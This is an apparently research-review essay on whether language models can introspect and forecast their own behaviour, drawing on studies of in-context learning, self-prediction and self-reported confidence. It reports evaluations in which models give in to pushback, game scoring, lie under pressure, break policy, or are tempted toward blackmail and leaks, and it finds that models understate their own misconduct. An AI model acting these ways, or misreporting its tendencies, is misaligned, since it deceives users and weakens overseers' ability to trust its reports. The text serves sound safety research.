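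Real training data may not be evenly spread. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data and did not explore the effect of changing the prior. Aswadi and colleagues varied the number of distinct tasks in training. To find a transformer's prior, they let it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and computed the frequencies in each one. Starting from a prompt containing data gives the posterior instead. With only eight tasks in training, the prior concentrated on those eight. With more tasks, the posterior moved towards the one an evenly spread prior would give. At an intermediate number, the transformers first approximated the general solution, then gradually returned to the memorised one later in training.

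If language models work similarly, a model that met only a few types of assistant in training might treat any record of its behaviour as evidence for the nearest familiar type, though nobody has shown this. Aswadi and colleagues suggest studying it in small transformers whose prior is a mixture of behavioural personas, but they don't know whether their method carries over to large language models. In their linear regression task, even the small transformers' posteriors on unfamiliar prompts matched neither the memorised nor the general solution, and the researchers could not tell whether the transformer or the method caused the mismatch.

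### Coin flips in language models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open language models on coin flips, where the correct probability is known. Given prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured heads. Telling the models the coin's bias had little effect. Those without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said, and instruction-tuned models did only somewhat better. Showing the models example flips worked much better. Three flips brought their probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 flips did not make them match it. A log of a model's past conduct may therefore shift its estimates more than a sentence stating how often the conduct occurred, even when both contain the same information.

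The models did not weigh all flips equally. Gupta and colleagues showed them 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips at 25%. They then fitted an update rule that shrinks the old counts before adding each new flip:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+1\ \text{ for heads},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+1\ \text{ for tails}.$$

After each flip, the count for the side that did not come up is multiplied by $\gamma$, with nothing added, and the estimated probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\gamma=1$. The fitted values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

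Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, which seems to understate the discount. Under this rule, even an endless record has a total weight of only $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips. This is about eight flips for Llama-3.1-8B, with $\gamma=0.88$, and about two for its instruction-tuned version, with $\gamma=0.47$. If a model with $\gamma=0.88$ read a long record of disputes with a steady surrender rate of 0.30, its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.115, against 0.046 for an equal-weight count of 100 cases. The fits may exaggerate the forgetting, because the coin's bias changed midway and a model that forgot the early flips would do better. The models were also small and are now old. Still, a reader could easily mistake a fluent estimate based on the last few entries for one based on the whole record.

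### Is it Bayesian at all?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, challenged the Bayesian account more directly. They tested the martingale property, which requires that after $n$ observations the forecast for the next one equal the forecast for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n}).$$

To reach a later observation, the model has to generate the ones in between and add them to its context. These inventions contain no new information about the world, so on average they shouldn't move the forecast. Take the record with three surrenders in four disputes, for which the add-one estimate is 2/3. After one more simulated dispute the estimate becomes 5/7 or 4/7, and the average is unchanged:

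$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23.$$

Plain counting also passes the test, since $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac34$, so a failure is evidence against maximum likelihood estimation as much as against Bayesian estimation. Even the forgetful updating that Gupta and colleagues fitted has the martingale property, although its estimates depend on the order of the records, which shouldn't matter if the cases are interchangeable. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses any particular method.

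Falck and colleagues tested whether models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 follow Bayesian inference by giving them data from simple known sources and letting them continue it. With 50 zeros and ones in the context, most models passed over the next 25 symbols, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 symbols. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They call the effect "introspective hallucinations", because a model's forecasts shift as it reads its own output, and they regard the Bayesian hypothesis as falsified. That conclusion is fair for exact Bayesian inference. But small errors add up over long continuations, as they acknowledge, so a model that fails over 100 steps could still give a reasonable forecast for the next case.

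The Bayesian account has survived in looser forms. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still treats learning from context in large models as inference over hidden concepts. Kim, Lee and colleagues replied most directly to Falck and colleagues in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026). They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift was smaller when they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones, and also when they started the list with a few "seed" answers sampled from the model in the ordinary way.

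Probabilities can level off and still be wrong. On a test of common sense, the probabilities that emerged without seed answers favoured the correct answer only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model simply answered the question. Five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but they also increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20, even though the probabilities drifted less. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. A model could therefore forecast its own behaviour with perfect consistency and still be badly calibrated.

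### A record of one's own failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied records of a model's own performance rather than of coins or Markov chains. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, each paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Earlier contracts stayed in the context, along with the outcomes of those the model had accepted. They ran 512 such series.

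All the models were overconfident, and they still forecast success rates above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat, but its profits rose because it accepted only about half the contracts from the fifth one on. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the end.

Even a Bayesian who started out overconfident would remain somewhat overconfident after so few outcomes. Suppose a model starts at 0.80, with a prior worth ten cases, and then succeeds in four tasks out of eight. Its estimate should fall to 12/18, or 0.67, which is still too high. But the prior would have to be worth more than 230 cases for the same eight outcomes to lower the estimate by less than 0.01. A model whose estimate hardly changes either has an extremely strong prior or isn't using the record to make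 its forecast.

Where experience helped, models mostly learned to accept fewer contracts rather than choose better ones. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, and some smaller models got worse. Reporting a single average for law and arithmetic questions has the same weakness, because the overall rate improves while the individual forecasts stay poor. More experience within one task did not reliably help either. On longer programming tasks, where models gave a new forecast after every step, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, of the ten models tested, became substantially less overconfident.

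Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in the contract experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting. Models that can reason about their record might use it better. The forecasts seem to have influenced the models' choices, since their decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. The poor decisions came mainly from those probabilities being too optimistic.

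### Counting the wrong cases

The contract experiment also shows how a record can become unrepresentative. A model learned the outcomes of only the contracts it accepted. If it declined the tasks that looked hard, its record would consist of easy ones, and its success rate on those would be a poor guide to how it would do on the harder ones.

The problem is worse if the record comes from an earlier version of the model. Let the old version give in to pushback at the rate $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new one at $p_{\text{new}}$. For a frequency $\hat p$ computed from $n$ old cases, the expected squared error as a forecast of the new version is

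$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p_{\text{new}})^2\big]=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{n}+(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}})^2.$$

More cases shrink only the first term. If further training lowered the rate from 0.30 to 0.10, the typical error is 0.205 with 100 old cases and 0.200 with 10,000. The standard error computed from the record drops from 0.046 to 0.0046, so the estimate looks ten times as precise even though its actual error has barely changed. Smoothing does not help, because its effect also fades as the record grows.

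A log can also become misleading when conditions change, even if the weights stay the same. A model's rate of giving in depends on the temperature, so a log made at one temperature gives the wrong rate for another. The rate also depends on the mix of cases. If the model that gives in on 60% of law questions and 10% of arithmetic questions has a log of 80 arithmetic and 20 law questions, the logged rate will be about 0.20, but users who ask equal numbers of each will see 0.35. The model can count only the matching cases if the log records each question's subject, but without that record no way of counting can recover the difference.

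Bondaschi and colleagues studied a simplified version of this problem, in which a special symbol in the sequence marks the switch to a new Markov chain. The best strategy is to discard all counts at that symbol and start again, and Mamba learned to do this. A log that marks each model update would allow the same strategy, but each restart would begin with only the prior. The seed answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment avoid the problem because they come from the current model answering the current question.

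One can also keep the old record at reduced weight. Suppose the old version gave in 30 times in 100 and the new one has given in 2 times in 20. Pooling all the cases gives 32/120, or 0.27, while the new cases alone give 0.10 with a standard error of 0.067. Counting each old case as a tenth of a case gives 5/30, or 0.17. The right weight depends on how much the update changed the model's behaviour, and the old record contains no information about that.

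## The case that models can put their own tendencies into words

A model's weights, together with the prompt and the sampling settings, determine how likely it is to give in, refuse or do anything else. The same weights also produce its answer when someone asks how it would behave. That answer could therefore draw on the quantities that drive the behaviour. If it did, it would stay correct after every update, unlike an old log, and nobody would have to count cases.

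Researchers call this ability introspection. Many also say that introspection requires privileged access, meaning the model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. A chat assistant that predicts it will be polite doesn't demonstrate privileged access, because anyone could have guessed that.

### An outsider with the same evidence

Most later work builds on a comparison that Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) devised in *Looking Inward*. They recorded a model's responses to short prompts at temperature zero, then asked it hypothetical questions about how it would respond to those prompts. For example, if the model completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the hypothetical question quotes that prompt and asks for the second character of the response, so the right answer is "u". Asking for a property of the response stops the model from ignoring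 the question and responding to the quoted prompt instead. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions with the correct answers, then tested it on datasets it hadn't seen in training. Before this fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

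That improvement could come entirely from patterns in the examples, so they also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Even with more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

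These scores concern single choices. To test something closer to a probability, Binder and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 1. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of its responses, so a well-calibrated model should answer "a" to the hypothetical question about that character 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples had contained only each model's top answer, so information about how likely the alternatives were must have come from within the model. Llama's gains were smaller for other properties.

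This is the study's best evidence that the model has access to the acting distribution, but the model never stated a percentage. The researchers had to ask it each hypothetical question 20 times and count the answers. Someone who wants to know how often the model says "cat" could just as well give it the original prompt 20 times.

Another experiment tests whether a model's self-predictions become outdated, as a log can, when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had therefore shifted towards the new behaviour, which a log would not have done,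 but most of them were still wrong.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use self-simulation, in which the network works out its response internally and extracts the property in question before writing anything. This would explain why the models could predict a letter but not the name of the main character in a story they would write, since the name depends on text they haven't produced yet. For the same reason, self-simulation would be a poor way to predict that a model will give in after two paragraphs of argument.

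Attempts to find the same advantage elsewhere have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if the prompt were different. Training helped, but each model learned to judge claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. The models are small and the task is different, so this result and the earlier one could both be right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, is more sceptical of such demonstrations in general.

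Some evidence that models know their own choices comes from their behavior rather than from self-reports. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) showed models a question they had answered before, told them their answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. The earlier answer wasn't in the prompt, so a model could avoid repeating it only by working out what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the models their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told to than in the control, though the effect was modest. As in Binder and colleagues' main test, a model had to anticipate a single choice, not estimate how often it would make that choice.

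### Forecasting a decision before the reasoning

Naphade and colleagues offer a definition that does cover rates. They write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that a model produces the token $a$ after the text $s$, and call the model introspective about a function $f$ if it can accurately compute $f(\pi,s)$ without reasoning in writing. One such function is the expected value of some property $g$ of the next $K$ tokens:

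$$f(\pi,s)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{1:K}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[g(s,a_{1:K})\big].$$

If $g$ equals 1 when the response gives in and 0 when it doesn't, and $K$ is large enough to cover the whole response, this expected value is the probability of giving in. A model that computed this probability and wrote it down would be giving a faithful report.

Their test of long-range self-prediction used 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each, chosen because three judge models disagreed strongly about them. Each model first reasoned through each dilemma step by step ten times, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. In a separate prompt, they told the model that it was about to reason through the dilemma and asked it to predict the probabilities it would reach. They also asked for its immediate probabilities, without mentioning reasoning.

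The test does not match the definition, because the prompts had the model write down a probability for each option after reasoning instead of choosing one. Naphade and colleagues therefore compared one stated distribution with the average of ten others. As in the earlier coin example, a model could write 0.70 for option A and still pick A every time, so its prediction could score perfectly without being a faithful report.

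Across their four tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p=0.021$). The other three tasks were predicting a word in the model's own response, recognising which of several paraphrased questions had produced a response, and guessing a secret word from clues the model had written. The other models had no examples of the target's behaviour, whereas Binder and colleagues gave their outside models thousands. Models without examples are easier to beat, so an advantage over them is weaker evidence of privileged access.

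The most striking result concerns GPT-5.2. Its predictions were much closer to its reasoned probabilities than its immediate answers were, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Naphade and colleagues say this "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour. That seems too strong, because the divergence heavily penalises overconfidence, and a model could reduce it just by hedging. Suppose the reasoned probability of option A is 0.60 and the immediate one is 0.95:

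| Forecast for option A | Divergence from 0.60, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.95 (immediate answer) | 0.80 |
| 0.70 (prediction of reasoned answer) | 0.033 |
| 0.50 (no knowledge at all) | 0.029 |

The prediction is much better than the immediate answer but slightly worse than a coin flip. Comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with a constant forecast of 0.50 would help distinguish self-knowledge from caution.

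Naphade and colleagues' findings from inside another model, Qwen3-32B, fit either explanation. When they asked it to predict its reasoned answer, one of its later layers spread attention more widely over the dilemma than when they asked for an immediate answer. Copying the wider pattern into the immediate-answer run produced about 24% of the difference between the two answers at that layer. The request to predict evidently changes how the model processes the dilemma, but attending to more of the text could make an answer more careful without giving the model any information about its future reasoning.

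### Reporting what training instilled

A tendency that researchers have instilled themselves is easier to check, because they know what the right answer should be. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, among them a Macbeth who shops for condos, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The decision-maker chooses whichever option has the larger weighted sum

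$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's normalised value for it. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models had actually learned from thousands of new choices, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

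The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result. Further fine-tuning on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for decision-makers outside those examples. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for new characters, whose preferences nobody had instilled.

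Of the studies so far, this one comes closest to a numerical report about general conduct, because the models gave numerical weights that describe a rule behind many choices. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning a model on a set of choices might also teach it to describe the matching preferences, without the description depending on the process that makes the choices. The reported weights would then only correlate with the behaviour.

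A correlation also does not show that the reported numbers are accurate. If a model gives in to pushback at rates of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 in three subjects and reports 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the correlation is 1, yet every report is 0.30 too low. People could use such reports to find the subject where the model gives in most often, but they would need to measure its behaviour to correct the numbers.

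The same limitation applies to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), which tested a more worrying tendency. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to undo the damage by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' responses to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Across 15 models, the self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

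The models trained on trivia show where the match breaks down. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Trivia models, average of three sizes | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Retraining improved the self-ratings much more than the behaviour. The largest model's measured score fell to 0.18, which implies an average of about 0.55 for the two smaller models. Anyone who used the self-ratings to check whether retraining had worked would have been falsely reassured about the smaller two.

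Neither column shows how often a model responds harmfully. For each prompt, Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten responses, and a model that responds harmfully one time in ten will do so at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. The self-ratings may also reflect a habit of answering wrongly rather than self-awareness. A model that has learned to answer trivia wrongly might also give the wrong answer to "Are you harmless or harmful?", and for a model that used to be harmless, that answer is "harmful". This objection applies less to the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings also rose, to 0.36, with measured harmfulness at 0.39.

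### Where a stated confidence comes from

The studies above compare models' reports with their behaviour. Others have looked inside the network for the source of a reported number, mostly the model's confidence that an answer is correct. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had the model answer a trivia question, then showed it the question and its own answer and asked for a confidence rating.

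The researchers found that the model assesses an answer as soon as it has read it, before it has to give a rating. The activations (the model's intermediate values) at the line break right after the answer contain this assessment, and later layers carry it to the position where the rating appears. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Interfering with the position just before the answer, from which the model produces the answer's first token, had no such effect.

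The rating also reflects more than the output probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

This is good evidence that a stated number can depend on an internal quantity. But its independence from output probabilities is a drawback in a report about the model's own behaviour, because a number that comes mostly from elsewhere has no reason to match how often the model gives an answer. The model also makes the assessment after it answers, so the assessment is not a forecast of its behaviour.

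In a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. They added patterns of activity associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's activations. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Confidence therefore influences what the model does. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence also helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after they accounted for the output probabilities.

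Even so, a confidence rating isn't a forecast of declining. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated that the model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, computed from output probabilities, was about 77%. The change from one to the other was gradual:

$$\Pr(\text{decline})\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{(c-77)/20}},$$

where $c$ is the confidence in percent, for a question of average difficulty. At 90% confidence, this gives a 34% chance of declining. Someone who knows only that the model is 90% confident wouldn't guess that it will decline a third of such questions. They would also need to know the threshold and how sharply the model applies it, and the researchers had to infer both from 1,000 decisions.

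Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report internal states unrelated to the correctness of their answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "poetry", to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and identified the concept before writing anything that would give it away. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found similar detection in open-weight models and traced it to a two-stage circuit, in which features in early layers respond to the injection and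 suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Models that had only been pretrained lacked this circuit.

Lindsey requires that a report be accurate and that it would change if the internal state changed. His injections test the second condition directly, which most studies of self-report can't do. But he calls models' ability to report their states "highly unreliable", and the states he tests are present while the model answers. A tendency to give in to users who object may not be present in the activations when someone asks about it, because no user has objected yet.

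### One conversation or two

Developers would like to ask a model about its conduct once and rely on the answer in later conversations. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether that works for 11 models on four tasks. Their questionnaires asked about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a risky card game. They varied the temperature, the system prompt and other conditions, and measured whether each model's answers and behaviour rose and fell together.

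The first two columns of figures below give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show how well each of them, under the same settings, agreed between the two set-ups:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
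| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour over the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models still described themselves in fairly similar ways, but their behaviour changed. Apparently the questionnaire had influenced their behaviour, because they could read their own answers during the task. A self-report of this kind is partly an instruction, so it may be accurate only in the conversation that contains it.

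The relationship between reported and actual implicit bias is stable but reversed. When models expressed a stronger intention to categorise people without bias, their choices followed stereotypes more closely. The reports are false, but a researcher who knew about the reversal could still use them to predict behaviour.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 detailed personas to test whether a firmer identity would make their behaviour match their self-descriptions. The models described themselves more consistently between conversations, but their behaviour did not come to match those descriptions. When self-description and behaviour were tested in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between the two, of about 0.65, and both did worse with personas. Llama 3.3 70B also forecast a surrender rate of 0% for every exam subject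 in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Its answers about itself can evidently match its behaviour on some tasks without providing a usable number on another.

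## The case that models' self-descriptions are generic

When Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would never give in to pushback, it may have been describing AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar also asked it how often "a capable AI assistant" would give in, and it again answered 0% for the exam subject they use as an example. They argue that this is typical, and that a model's description of how it would behave is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave, biased in the model's favour.

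A generic description can still be fairly accurate, because AI assistants resemble one another. To find out whether a self-report contains anything specific to the model, we have to check whether it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

### Changing the subject of the question

Blandfort and Pawar ran this kind of check on nine behavioural evaluations. Five used single questions or short exchanges to measure how accurately models answered exam questions, how often they gave in to pushback, how often they chose an answer they believed wrong because it earned more points, how often they lied under pressure, and whether they treated loan and job applicants differently by demographic group. Two more cast the model as an airline's customer service agent and measured how often it broke company policy or passed the customer to a human. The last two tested whether models could be tempted to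 use forbidden tools or, in extreme scenarios, to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. The twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus two versions each of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning on and one with it off.

Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions, such as different exam subjects. A model's score is the correlation between its forecast rates and the measured rates across those conditions. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores zero.

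Even a perfect forecaster would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. The best it could expect is the noise ceiling,

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the true rates}}{\text{variance of the measured rates}}}.$$

If a model's true rates differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.10, and measuring them on a few questions each adds an error of the same size, the measured variance is twice the true variance and the ceiling is 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar discarded combinations of model and evaluation with a lower ceiling than that. They also chose the settings for each method on one set of conditions and wrote down 13 expectations before scoring the forecasts on conditions they had held back. Nine of the 13 came out as they had specified. The average scores on the held-back conditions were:

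| Information supplied | Who forecasts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
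| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody; the average serves as the forecast | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking models about themselves did not. When models could see the exact questions, the self version scored 0.03 lower than the generic version (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.10 to 0.03). Models were also no better at using their own records than other models' records. Across six models, forecasts correlated 0.24 with behaviour when the record was the model's own and 0.25 when it was another model's.

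The 0.35 from other models' answers looks more damning than it is, because it comes from an average of ten or eleven forecasts, and averaging removes noise. If ten forecasts each correlate 0.25 with the behaviour and 0.45 with one another, their average correlates

$$0.25\,\sqrt{\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.45}}\approx 0.35,$$

even though no single one of them is better than the model's own. A fairer test compares the same answers with different models' behaviour. Forecasts from the exact questions correlated 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Whatever they contained about the particular model was worth about 0.02.

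Self-forecasts may seem generic because the models differ little in the behaviour being forecast. This is true of exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to each model. For breaking airline policy, the share is about 97%, so self-knowledge could have improved forecasts most there, yet forecasts from the exact questions correlated only 0.11 with behaviour. But this evaluation had just seven held-out conditions. A correlation over seven points has a standard error of about 0.4, and averaging over eleven models reduces that to 0.12 at best. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation. The evidence that self-forecasts are generic is therefore much stronger for short exchanges than for long ones.

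The forecasts from exact questions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not provide. After adjusting for that behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar still found a correlation of 0.12, mostly from the evaluations of demographic bias and pushback. This could reflect slight self-knowledge or careful reading of the questions.

### Forecasts of exactly zero

Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models that saw only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on average, than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

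One reason seems to be that the two questions prompt different kinds of answer. "How often would you do this?" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", which translates to zero. In a follow-up test on six models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question to an AI agent in general, the share fell to 49%. Spelling out the misconduct made the denials stronger. One Gemini model's average forecast for choosing wrong answers to earn points fell from 0.75 to 0.00 once the question described the behaviour that way. A model may also have an incentive to understate its forecasts, but a habit of stating policies would lower them even without one.

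The 0.15 is the difference between the self-reports and the generic answers, not the error of either. For choosing wrong answers to earn points, forecasts about the model itself were only 0.02 too low on average, while the generic forecasts were 0.31 too high. Over all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 0.25 for the self question, as large as stating 0.10 when the true rate is 0.35, and 0.27 for the generic one. Except in the demographic bias evaluation, which scores a difference between two rates, this error is the total variation distance between the stated and measured distributions for a yes-or-no behaviour. Asking about AI agents in general removes most of the average understatement but doesn't make the individual forecasts more accurate.

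These averages also exclude the models for which "I would not" was the correct answer. In the extreme scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no misaligned action in any of 24 conditions, with 20 runs of each condition. A forecast of 0% would have been correct or nearly correct, but Blandfort and Pawar dropped these cases because they could not compute a correlation when the behavior did not vary. Excluding them makes "I would not" look less reliable than it was across all the models they tested.

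### A reported number is another predicted token

The way developers train language models gives a reason to expect generic self-descriptions. In the sentence "I would give in about 10% of the time", the "10" is a token like any other, and the model draws it from its output probabilities. Let $q$ be a question about how often an assistant gives in and $v$ the number that follows it in a training text. Let $x$ be an actual dispute and $w$ the reply. Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss that includes the terms

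$$-\sum_{(q,v)}\log p_\theta(v\mid q)\;-\;\sum_{(x,w)}\log p_\theta(w\mid x).$$

The first sum is smallest when the model writes each number as often as that number follows such questions in the training text. The second is smallest when the model gives in as often as the people and assistants in the training text do. Neither sum compares the number $v$ with the probability of giving in after $x$.

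Suppose 100 passages in the training text state how often AI assistants give in to mistaken objections, and 60 of them put the rate at 5%, 30 at 10% and 10 at 50%. A model that fits these passages will usually answer "5%", and its answers will average 11%. Further training could then raise the rate at which the model itself gives in from 35% to 60% without making it predict the passages any less well, so nothing would cause the stated number to rise. The two-layer counting transformer had the same problem when it counted earlier statements to write a percentage but counted earlier actions to choose how to act.

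Post-training could connect a model's reported probabilities to its behaviour, but only if someone measured that behaviour and rewarded reports that matched it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary preference tuning doesn't do this.

If this explanation is right, models trained on similar text should describe themselves similarly even when they behave differently, and they did. On demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated 0.74 with one another but only 0.35 with each model's own behaviour. On the evaluation with forbidden tools, every model gave the same flat denial.

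However, both sums depend on the same weights, so the loss allows a mismatch between a model's self-descriptions and its behavior but doesn't require one. A network that can compute how it would reply to $x$ might use that computation when it answers $q$. The loss doesn't reward this directly, so there is reason to expect any such link to be weak, but experiments are needed to determine whether it exists.

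### Looking for a link inside the model

Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for a link between what models say about sentences and the probabilities they assign to them. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and computed each model's direct preference,

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a stated preference from the probabilities of its answers. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. The comparison included models that differed only in their random starting point. This is a stricter control than the one Binder and colleagues used, because two very different models may predict each other badly for reasons unrelated to introspection.

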